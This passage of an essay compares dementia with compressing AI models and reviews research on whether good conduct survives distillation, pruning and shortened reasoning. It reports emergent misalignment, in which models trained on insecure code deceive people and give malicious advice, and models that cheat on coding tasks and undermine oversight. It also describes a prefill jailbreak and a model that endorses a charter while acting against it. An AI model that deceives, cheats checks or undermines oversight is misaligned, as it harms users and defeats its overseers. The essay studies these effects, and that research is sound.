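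Max Harms, another AI safety researcher, takes a position between theirs. He thinks that corrigibility is fairly simple, that current methods could teach a model to imitate it in familiar settings, and that a nearly corrigible system might help people make it more so. Unlike Christiano, he does not expect corrigibility to emerge unaided in systems trained to satisfy people's immediate preferences, and he wants developers to make it a system's only goal. He is unsure whether the pull towards corrigibility would be stronger than the tendency to drift away from it. If he is right, a student distilled from an ordinary helpful chatbot would have little corrigibility to inherit, while a student of a model trained for corrigibility might copy it well enough for developers to improve it.

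Christiano's argument applies better to his own scheme than to ordinary compression. His basin depends on a system that notices errors and helps to fix them while people build its successor. When a company distils a chatbot once and releases the result, usually neither the teacher nor the student does this. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the basin as an abstract picture of engineers testing a system, finding problems and designing fixes. If the engineers stop testing after distillation, no one corrects a student whose disposition differs from its teacher's.

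### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Experiments have tested whether simpler traits pass from teacher to student. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect they named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550". They discard any answer that contains more than numbers and train a student model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says "cat", although its training data never mentioned cats.

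The effect is most reliable when the teacher and the student start as copies of the same model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A working model's internal state is a long list of numbers. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to that state can change how the model behaves. Telling a model that it loves owls has much the same effect as adding a steering vector.

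The vector makes the model more likely to mention owls, and it slightly changes which numbers the model writes, in a way specific to that model. A student that began as a copy of the model can reproduce those number patterns by learning the same vector, which also makes the student more likely to mention owls. A different model would not learn that vector from the same patterns.

Blank and colleagues supported this by resetting students to their original values along the learned direction, which removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour. They also found that traits such as a love of raccoons or giraffes, whose vectors could not change a model's stated preferences, did not pass to students. A disposition can therefore be represented compactly, since one list of a few thousand numbers carried much of the trait in a model with about seven billion weights.

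However, this way of passing on a trait is fragile. Most of these experiments used LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. In Nief and colleagues' best result with Qwen's default instructions, students mentioned wolves in 50.4% of their answers, up from 8.9% before training. When the researchers removed those instructions, which had accompanied every training example, the figure was only 12.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with methods like LoRA, so it may matter little to developers who train all of a student's weights.

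A liking for owls is also very different from good will. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that when a teacher model loves owls, researchers cannot tell whether the student inherits the love or only a tendency to think of owls. Similarly, a student that often mentioned kindness might only tend to think of kindness, without valuing it.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested the repeated copying that Christiano's scheme would require. They trained three teachers to prefer owls, then had each one produce numbers to train a fresh copy of the original model. That copy produced numbers to train the next, and so on for ten generations. The teachers mentioned owls in all of their answers about animals, the first generation of students in 55.6%, and the tenth in 21.1%. After the first generation, the rate fell by an average of about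 10% per generation.

The researchers picked two of the three teachers because few of their outputs would fail the numbers-only filter, so other chains might lose the trait sooner. The students also learned only from numbers, and no one corrected them. A teacher that answered ordinary questions might pass on more of the trait. But the result shows how much a trait can fade when nothing restores it.

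A model can also keep a trait that tests of its answers would miss. After the researchers removed the default instructions, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal state was still shifted in the teachers' direction on every prompt.

### Attitudes to harm in ordinary science answers

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) studied a trait much closer to good will, using students that started as different models from their teachers. They trained two copies of Qwen3-32B as teachers on the same 22 scenarios. One learned to accept a risk of harm to people to get a job done, and the other learned to avoid it. Both teachers then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions. The researchers kept only the correct answers, and the data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

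The researchers trained smaller models on these answers, then gave those models management decisions in which meeting a goal would put people at risk. The table shows how often each model avoided the harm.

| Model | Harm-accepting version or teacher | Harm-avoiding version or teacher | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers, Qwen3-32B | 24.9% | 56.3% | 31.4 |
| Students, Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 |
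| Students, Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 51.5% | 23.5 |

The gap between the students was about 88% as large as the gap between their teachers for Qwen2.5-7B and about 75% as large for Granite, although the students' training included nothing about safety. Part of the students' gap came from the roughly 2% of words where the other teacher would have chosen a different word. When the researchers left those words out of the training, the gap shrank to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.5 for Granite.

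These students did not inherit their teachers' whole character. Their rates of refusing direct harmful requests did not consistently follow their teachers'. Students of the harm-avoiding teacher also became less willing than the original models to take the practical option when only property was at risk, so some of the change may have been general caution. Teachers based on a Mistral model had a weaker effect, and almost none on Granite.

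Where the effect occurred, it was hard to remove. Supervised safety training, in which a model imitates example answers, made the students avoid harm less often. Preference optimization, which trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones, made them avoid harm more often, but a student of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided it less often than a student of the unaltered teacher. A developer who chooses a teacher only for its correct answers may therefore pass on an attitude without anyone noticing.

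### Narrow lessons that change conduct broadly

Training on one kind of bad behaviour can also change how a model behaves in general. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes how Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code when users had not asked for it. The models then gave malicious advice, deceived people and expressed harmful preferences in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure code did not change this way. Neither did models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

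One explanation is that a model learns many possible characters, or personas, from its initial training text, and that bad examples strengthen a malicious one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of internal directions that existed before the harmful training. Blocking those directions during training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had received no harmful training raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

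Changes in character can also be reversed. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) changed single internal features. This produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in well-behaved models and brought the rate almost back to normal in misaligned ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that ordinary training on 200 harmless examples was also enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

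Training also seems to produce broad changes more easily than narrow ones. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

In distillation, a student could learn both everyday honesty and honesty under pressure from ordinary prompts if the two depend on the same internal directions. Honesty under pressure would then need little extra capacity. But a teacher that gave bad answers in one subject could make its student worse in many others. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that the outcome of training on a mixture of correct and incorrect examples depends on the share that are incorrect.

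Character probably changes in groups of related traits, not all at once. In the same research, models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight, without becoming broadly misaligned. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that traits pass to students in clusters, so a student may acquire a trait related to its teacher's instead of the same one. Researchers still disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three explanations (a hidden persona, the intention that the data imply, and the training process itself) and notes that differences between experiments have made it impossible to test these explanations against one another.

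### Reasoning models gain ability and lose safety

Some evidence comes from distilled reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and were not built to study character. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), DeepSeek gave its 671-billion-weight R1 model safety training based on 106,000 labelled prompts. DeepSeek then trained much smaller Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 of R1's outputs, but documented no separate safety training for them.

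*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a distilled R1 model was less safe than the original small model in every safety test. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), Kini, Reddy and colleagues found that safety scores on one set of harmful prompts fell from 80% in the original models to 20% in the distilled ones. In the same study, scores on a standard mathematics test rose from 49.8% to 70.8%, though this comparison included some reasoning models made by other methods.

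Both studies compared the students with themselves before distillation rather than with their teachers. The results show that distillation damaged conduct the students already had, but they don't measure how much of R1's conduct the students failed to inherit. R1 may not have been an ideal teacher, since *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* found it much less safe than OpenAI's o3-mini.

*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) reports that six distilled students identified risky content with an average accuracy of 74.0%, down from 76.2% before distillation. The average for the six students and their teacher, R1, was 73.6%, which implies about 71% for R1 alone. The students could therefore recognise danger about as well as R1 could, but these scores do not show whether they would refuse a dangerous request.

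The teacher's character may have little to do with some of these losses. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks can weaken a student's existing tendency to refuse. The main cause was the format of the student's training prompts. Using the usual chat format for the student consistently reduced safety, while using it only for the teacher did little harm.

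Student models do much better when a good teacher explicitly covers safety. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), researchers trained the same distilled student, with seven billion weights, on safety reasoning from three different teachers. They then measured how often harmful prompts succeeded on HarmBench, a standard test, and how well the student solved school mathematics problems.

| Teacher | Harmful prompts that succeeded | Mathematics accuracy |
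|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14.3% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.3% | 84.4% |
| The student's own model | 76.8% | 80.5% |

The safest student model was also the best at mathematics, so seven billion weights were enough for both safety and mathematical skill. Other students of this size may therefore behave badly mostly because of what their developers chose to teach them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that models distilled without permission lack necessary protections. Anthropic has a commercial interest in discouraging such copying, but the warning is plausible, because a competitor who wants a model's coding ability will collect examples of its code and has no reason to collect examples of its refusals.

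### Shortening a model's reasoning

Developers can also save money by making a reasoning model write fewer intermediate steps. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of doing this in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, and the table gives their main results for Qwen3-8B. L1 trains the model to reason within a length limit, and TokenSkip removes less important words from its reasoning. The last method, which the researchers developed themselves, trains the model to be both brief and safe.

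| Method | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmful multi-step tasks completed | Knowledge test in 29 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.8% | 55.5% | 65.9% |
| L1, exact length | 58.8% | 61.7% | 68.2% |
| Instruction to be concise | 63.0% | 52.0% | 69.0% |
| TokenSkip | 65.3% | 54.3% | 60.3% |
| Training for brevity and safety | 65.0% | 55.4% | 65.6% |

L1 made the model less safe on both measures and slightly better on the knowledge test, the opposite of what the comparison with Alzheimer's disease would predict. TokenSkip reduced knowledge more than safety. Whether safety or knowledge suffers more therefore depends on the method, as it does with pruning and quantization.

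The instruction to be concise did not alter the model's weights, yet safe responses still fell by almost 6 points. However, the model also completed fewer harmful multi-step tasks. A model that reasons less may have less opportunity to notice that a request is harmful, just as a hurried pharmacist may miss a forged prescription that she would have refused to fill. Some of the safety lost with briefer reasoning could therefore be a loss of judgement, with no change in what the model is disposed to do once it recognises harm.

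A model can reason more briefly without becoming less safe. When Zeng and colleagues applied their own method to a distilled DeepSeek model with eight billion weights, the share of its responses that were safe rose from 71.5% to 82.2%.

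## Where does the comparison between dementia and compression break down?

The comparison breaks down mainly because the likely reasons that goodwill outlasts memory in some patients do not apply to compressed models. Alzheimer's disease probably spares concern for others because of where its damage begins, whereas pruning and quantization usually affect the whole network. Human kindness also depends on emotion and decades of habit, while a model's good conduct comes largely from the last stages of its training. A distilled model may never have had the ability it supposedly lost. The comparison can still suggest questions to test, but it is a poor basis for predicting what a compressed model will lose first.

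### Damage in one place or everywhere

Compression usually has no equivalent of the regions where Alzheimer's disease begins. Quantization rounds weights throughout the network, and a pruning method such as Wanda applies the same rule to each layer in turn. So even if good will lasts in a patient because of where the damage occurs, that gives no reason to expect good conduct to last in a compressed model. This difference also weakens the claim that compression resembles cognitive decline.

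A defender of the comparison could reply that models have specialised parts too, so damage spread over the whole network might still harm some functions more than others. Attempts to reproduce aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, provide some evidence for specialised parts. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that damaging components they had linked to particular types of aphasia produced more systematic, aphasia-like faults than random damage of the same size.

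*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for attention heads, the components that control how much each earlier word influences the next one. Disabling selected heads produced the intended type of aphasia in 38 of 42 settings, while disabling individual weights did so in only 25.

But these researchers were looking for damage that would cause particular symptoms. Their results suggest that an engineer could deliberately cause a model's equivalent of frontotemporal dementia, but not that rounding every weight to 4 bits would do so. The results also concern language rather than refusal, and the evidence on whether refusal depends on a few parts of a model is mixed.

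Even language breaks down differently in people and models. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set weights to zero in different parts of five small models. They then scored 112,426 of the models' outputs for symptoms of aphasia, and did the same for 6,000 responses from people with and without aphasia. The damaged models showed every symptom on the list, but in very different proportions and combinations from the patients. Roll and colleagues conclude that human aphasia depends heavily on how brains learn and process language, and is not a general result of damage to a language system. If they are right, there is even less reason to assume that moral conduct would break down in the same way in people and models.

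### Models damaged to speak like patients

Other researchers have damaged models to imitate dementia itself. Li, Knopman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-D*, used the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. In the most successful version for one set of recordings, they zeroed half of the values in one part of each attention head, in the first nine of the model's 12 layers. They then compared how well the intact and damaged models predicted people's descriptions of "Cookie Theft", a picture from a standard language test in which a boy climbs on a stool to take cookies. Their measure was

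ratio = perplexity of the intact model / perplexity of the damaged model.

Suppose a healthy woman's description has a perplexity of 20 for the intact model and 25 for the damaged one, a ratio of 0.8. The description of a patient who repeats herself and says "she" instead of "the mother" might have perplexities of 30 and 28, a ratio of about 1.07. A higher ratio suggests dementia, because the damaged model predicts unusual speech relatively well. This method correctly classified 85% of a test group of 24 patients and 24 healthy people.

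The damaged model's own writing also became more like patients' speech. Only about 50% of its words were distinct, compared with 72% for the intact model, and it usually chose more common words. But when the researchers instead damaged the table of numbers that represents individual words, the ratio barely distinguished patients from healthy people.

A follow-up, *Too Big to Fail* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2024), tested four sizes of GPT-2. To imitate dementia best, the researchers had to disable 9% of the attention heads in the smallest model, 24% and 54% in the middle two, and 90% in the largest, which has 1.5 billion weights. They compare this to cognitive reserve, the idea that some people can tolerate more brain damage than others before they show symptoms. In one study they cite, up to a quarter of older people with no sign of impairment had the brain changes of Alzheimer's disease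 when they died.

The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers used the same 48 people to choose the best level of damage and to measure accuracy. But larger models were also more resilient on a separate set of descriptions by healthy people. The two largest models predicted these descriptions almost as well as before until they had lost 40% to 50% of their attention heads.

Both studies compared speech patterns, not values, so they can't show whether a model that sounds like Edith in her last years would be as kind as she was. The researchers did not ask either version of GPT-2 whether the boy should be taking the cookies, and GPT-2 had no safety training to lose. A large model's reserve might protect both its language and its conduct, or only its language, in which case its conduct would fail first. In the 2022 paper, the researchers also warned against treating the damaged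 model as an accurate representation of human cognition or of any particular disease.

### Decline or upbringing

Edith knew her children's names for decades before she forgot them. A student model trained from scratch on a teacher's answers never had the teacher's abilities, so it is more like a child than a person with dementia. A doctor's six-year-old daughter cannot treat pneumonia, but she may already have learned from her mother that sick people need help.

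If distillation is a kind of upbringing, what a student model learns should depend on what its teacher shows it and how often. A child who sees her mother treat patients but never sees her admit a mistake may learn to treat patients but not to admit mistakes. This fits the distilled reasoning models that gained mathematical skill but became less safe. The comparison with dementia does not obviously explain that result.

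Faulty language alone cannot show whether a system has lost an ability or never had it. *A Systematic Review of NLP for Dementia* (2024) describes an experiment with a model that researchers had degraded to imitate patients' speech. The degraded model predicted young children's picture descriptions better than intact GPT-2, but was worse at predicting those of children over eight. So a small model that makes the same mistakes as a patient may never have learned to avoid them.

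A defender can fairly say that this objection applies only to distillation, since engineers who prune or quantize a model start with one that already has its abilities. Many student models are also trained before distillation, so they have conduct of their own to lose. Upbringing might even give some reason for hope, if children learn to care about others before they can do much to help. But the evidence for that would have to come from research on how children develop and how models learn, not from Edith's case.

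The comparison with upbringing also has limits. Emotional contagion in babies suggests that some of the roots of sympathy are present before much teaching, whereas a student model that starts with random weights has no such inclination for its teacher to build on.

### How deep a model's good conduct goes

Human kindness seems to depend on emotional responses that evolved before language. Even mice react to another mouse's fear. Veggi and Roveta (2025), in *Neurodegenerative Disorders in Criminal Offending and Cognitive Decline Among Aging Inmates*, link the loss of empathy in behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia to damage in the front of the temporal lobes. Habit matters too, so a woman who has visited sick neighbours for forty years may take one a cake without first thinking about why.

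Language models learn in a different order from people. They acquire most of their knowledge by predicting text, and developers usually add safety training afterwards. If good will lasts in people because they learned it early and practised it for decades, a model's good conduct should be less durable than its grasp of language.

Some evidence suggests that safety training is shallow. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports, citing Qi and colleagues (2024), that the training changes the probabilities of a model's next words almost only at the start of its reply. If an attacker can make a reply begin with "Sure, here are the steps", the model may go on to give them. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes this shallowness to how models learn to write word by word, which concentrates the training signal on the first words of a reply and weakens it later.

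However, "shallow" here describes where in a reply the training takes effect, not how easily damage to the weights would remove it. A tendency that affects only the first five words could still depend on millions of weights. Shallow training might make refusals fragile under compression, since the whole reply would depend on a few early choices, but that needs a separate test.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) comes closer to measuring durability. When aligned models were trained further, they tended to keep the patterns from their original training and lose those from their later alignment training. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more original training data. Compression rounds or removes weights instead of training them further, so it might have a different effect.

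Defenders can point to evidence that something deeper remains. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful reply. The model's internal state at that marker clearly distinguished harmful from harmless text, and the signal grew stronger as the reply went on. A model can therefore detect harm while helping to cause it. But someone with good will would act on that recognition, so the signal is only part of the evidence a defender needs.

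Developers can also train models to be less shallow. *ShallowDefend* describes a model that learns to assess a request before making a decision. Training changed the words throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision. Overwriting the decision made the rest of the reply safer or less safe to match, so the decision did influence what followed.

Another approach is to teach good conduct earlier. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text that included about 1% stories, articles and other documents in which AI systems behave well. On questions with a good and a bad option, these models chose the bad one 9% of the time, compared with 45% for ordinary models. When both groups had received the same safety training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 9% and 34%.

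The effects of early training do not always last this way. Models trained instead on extra documents about badly behaved AI systems were somewhat better behaved than ordinary models after the same safety training.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea of upbringing to a model's original training by adding short first-person comments on values to about 10% of the documents. One model's training included the comments from the beginning, and another's included them only near the end. The first ranked truthfulness and justice highest among its values, while the second favoured learning and creativity. In unfamiliar dilemmas, the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model with less training to 19 points in a larger one with more.

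The two studies' results differ on how early the lessons have to come. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding their documents only in the last 10% of the original training. But the studies used different documents and tests, and Minder and colleagues also found that late lessons helped models resist attempts to trick them into harmful answers. Late training may be enough to teach a model to refuse harmful requests but not to change its priorities.

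Values taught before the final stage of training can still be fragile. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, taught a model with more than 100 billion weights to choose trading ships according to a charter of fair principles. They then gave it 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones favouring profit, it followed the charter 13% of the time, though in conversation it endorsed the charter about as often as before.

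This resembles the behavior of patients with frontotemporal dementia who can say that an act is wrong but do it anyway. But only the 164 examples showed which motive the trainers preferred, so the model may have correctly learned a new instruction, whereas a patient who steals has not been given one.

None of these results shows how values learned at different stages would survive compression. Researchers could test this by pruning Minder and colleagues' two models by the same amount. If good conduct held up better, relative to other abilities, in the model that learned its values from the beginning, that would support the idea that good will is better protected when it is deeply learned.

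### What engineers choose to preserve

Engineers compress a model with particular scores in mind, whereas a disease has no goal. A company might produce twenty compressed versions and release the one that does best at mathematics and coding. If that version has stopped refusing harmful requests, we cannot conclude that mathematical ability inherently survives compression better than good conduct, because the company selected for mathematics and might not have measured refusals at all. This makes it harder to generalize from the order in which a commercial model loses its abilities.

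The 2024 study of GPT-2 suggests that distillation may discard useful information that common benchmarks do not test. This is plausible, but the study's evidence for it, which comes from the 2022 experiments, is weak. In those experiments, researchers trained BERT, a language model from Google, and DistilBERT, a smaller distilled version, to recognise dementia from speech. When the models were trained on conversations and tested on a large set of picture descriptions, BERT scored 0.70 and DistilBERT 0.47, where 0.5 is no better than chance. But when they were trained on picture descriptions and tested on conversations, DistilBERT did at least as well as BERT.

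Engineers could also measure conduct and keep only the compressed versions that still behave well. That would be a sensible way to make compressed models safer, but the good conduct would then survive because people protected it, so its survival wouldn't show that it was sturdy. A fairer test would include random damage, such as noise added to the weights, which nobody tunes to preserve a particular score.

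### Losing the power to do harm

Some of the harmlessness that families and police see in people with dementia comes from lost ability rather than lasting good will. Schroeter and colleagues found that recorded offending is low after diagnosis, which Veggi and Roveta attribute to death and cognitive decline. They say that in Alzheimer's disease, offending tends to appear in the middle stages, when confusion affects judgement, and that by the later stages patients often cannot coordinate a crime. Relatives may also have taken away patients' car keys and bank cards.

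Compression can instead increase the opportunity to do harm. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so more people may use it. If its weights are public, they can run copies on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor or withdraw them. Suppose a large model causes serious harm once in every million conversations and has 10 million conversations a day, so it causes serious harm 10 times a day. If a compressed version is half as likely to cause such harm per conversation but has 100 million conversations a day, it does so 50 times a day.

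A weaker model probably cannot do the kinds of serious harm that require expert skill, but it could still help a fraudster write a thousand friendly messages to lonely pensioners. Light compression may also be riskier than heavy compression. Veggi and Roveta note that people in the early stages of frontotemporal dementia often keep their physical and mental abilities while losing their inhibitions. A lightly compressed model that still writes fluently but no longer refuses harmful requests would be similar, except that it would have no relatives to notice the change.

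### What the comparison is still good for

*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) argues that researchers can learn from comparing how people and models fail, even without a complete theory of either. It draws on about 150 years of clinical observation of language loss. Records of how moral conduct breaks down are much thinner and depend heavily on relatives' ratings, so the same method can suggest hypotheses about conduct but cannot yet do much to confirm them.

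Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, show how to test such a comparison. They asked 88 people with aphasia to name 175 pictures, then gave the same pictures to a vision-language model after adding noise to its weights. The model chooses among words with related meanings, as people do, but has no process for assembling a word's sounds. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would struggle with the same pictures as the patients when errors involved meaning, such as "dog" for "cat", but not when they involved sound, such as "mat" for "cat".

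The results matched the prediction. In six of eight categories of response, the patients' and the model's results for individual pictures were moderately correlated (0.32 to 0.50). In the other two, which depend on sound, the correlations were 0.11 and 0.08 and could have been due to chance. But damaged models seldom confuse words that sound alike, which makes any correlation in these two categories harder to detect.

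Researchers could study moral conduct in the same way. A language model has no bodily reactions, such as a racing heart or churning stomach, but it was trained on a great deal of text about right and wrong. If patients with frontotemporal dementia behave badly because they have lost these reactions, damaged models should not fail in the same situations as the patients. Damaged models might fail in those situations if the patients instead have trouble acting on rules they know. Researchers would have to compare people and models scenario by scenario, because two groups can make the same number of bad choices for different reasons.

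The most useful idea from dementia is that knowing a rule, recognising harm and acting to prevent it are separate abilities, and a person can lose one while keeping another. That is a reason to test all three in a compressed model. The table shows where the comparison holds, where it fails and what evidence would decide each point.

| Point of comparison | What matches | What does not match | Evidence that would decide |
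|---|---|---|---|
| Order of loss | Rare facts tend to go before common ones in semantic dementia and in damaged models | Symptoms of aphasia appear in different proportions in people and models | Conduct and ability, corrected for chance, at several levels of damage |
| Place of damage | Some parts of brains and models matter more for some functions | Disease starts in particular regions, while compression usually affects the whole network | Whether protecting the parts behind refusal also preserves good conduct |
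| History | A patient and a pruned model both once had the ability they lost | A distilled student may never have had it | A comparison of pruned and distilled models with equal ability |
| Source of good conduct | Early lessons can have lasting effects in both | People have emotions and decades of habit, while models learn much of their conduct late | Equal pruning of models that learned the same values early and late |
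| What survives | Some functions outlast others in both | Engineers tune compression to preserve chosen scores | Versions tuned for mathematics, versions tuned for refusal, and random damage |
| Saying and doing | Both can endorse a rule and break it | The gap follows brain damage in patients, but followed new training in the model that learned the charter | Whether pruning alone produces the same gap |
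| Power to do harm | Severe damage reduces it in both | Patients usually get more supervision, while a compressed model may get more users and less supervision | Tests of whether the model could still do harm, and records of how people use it |
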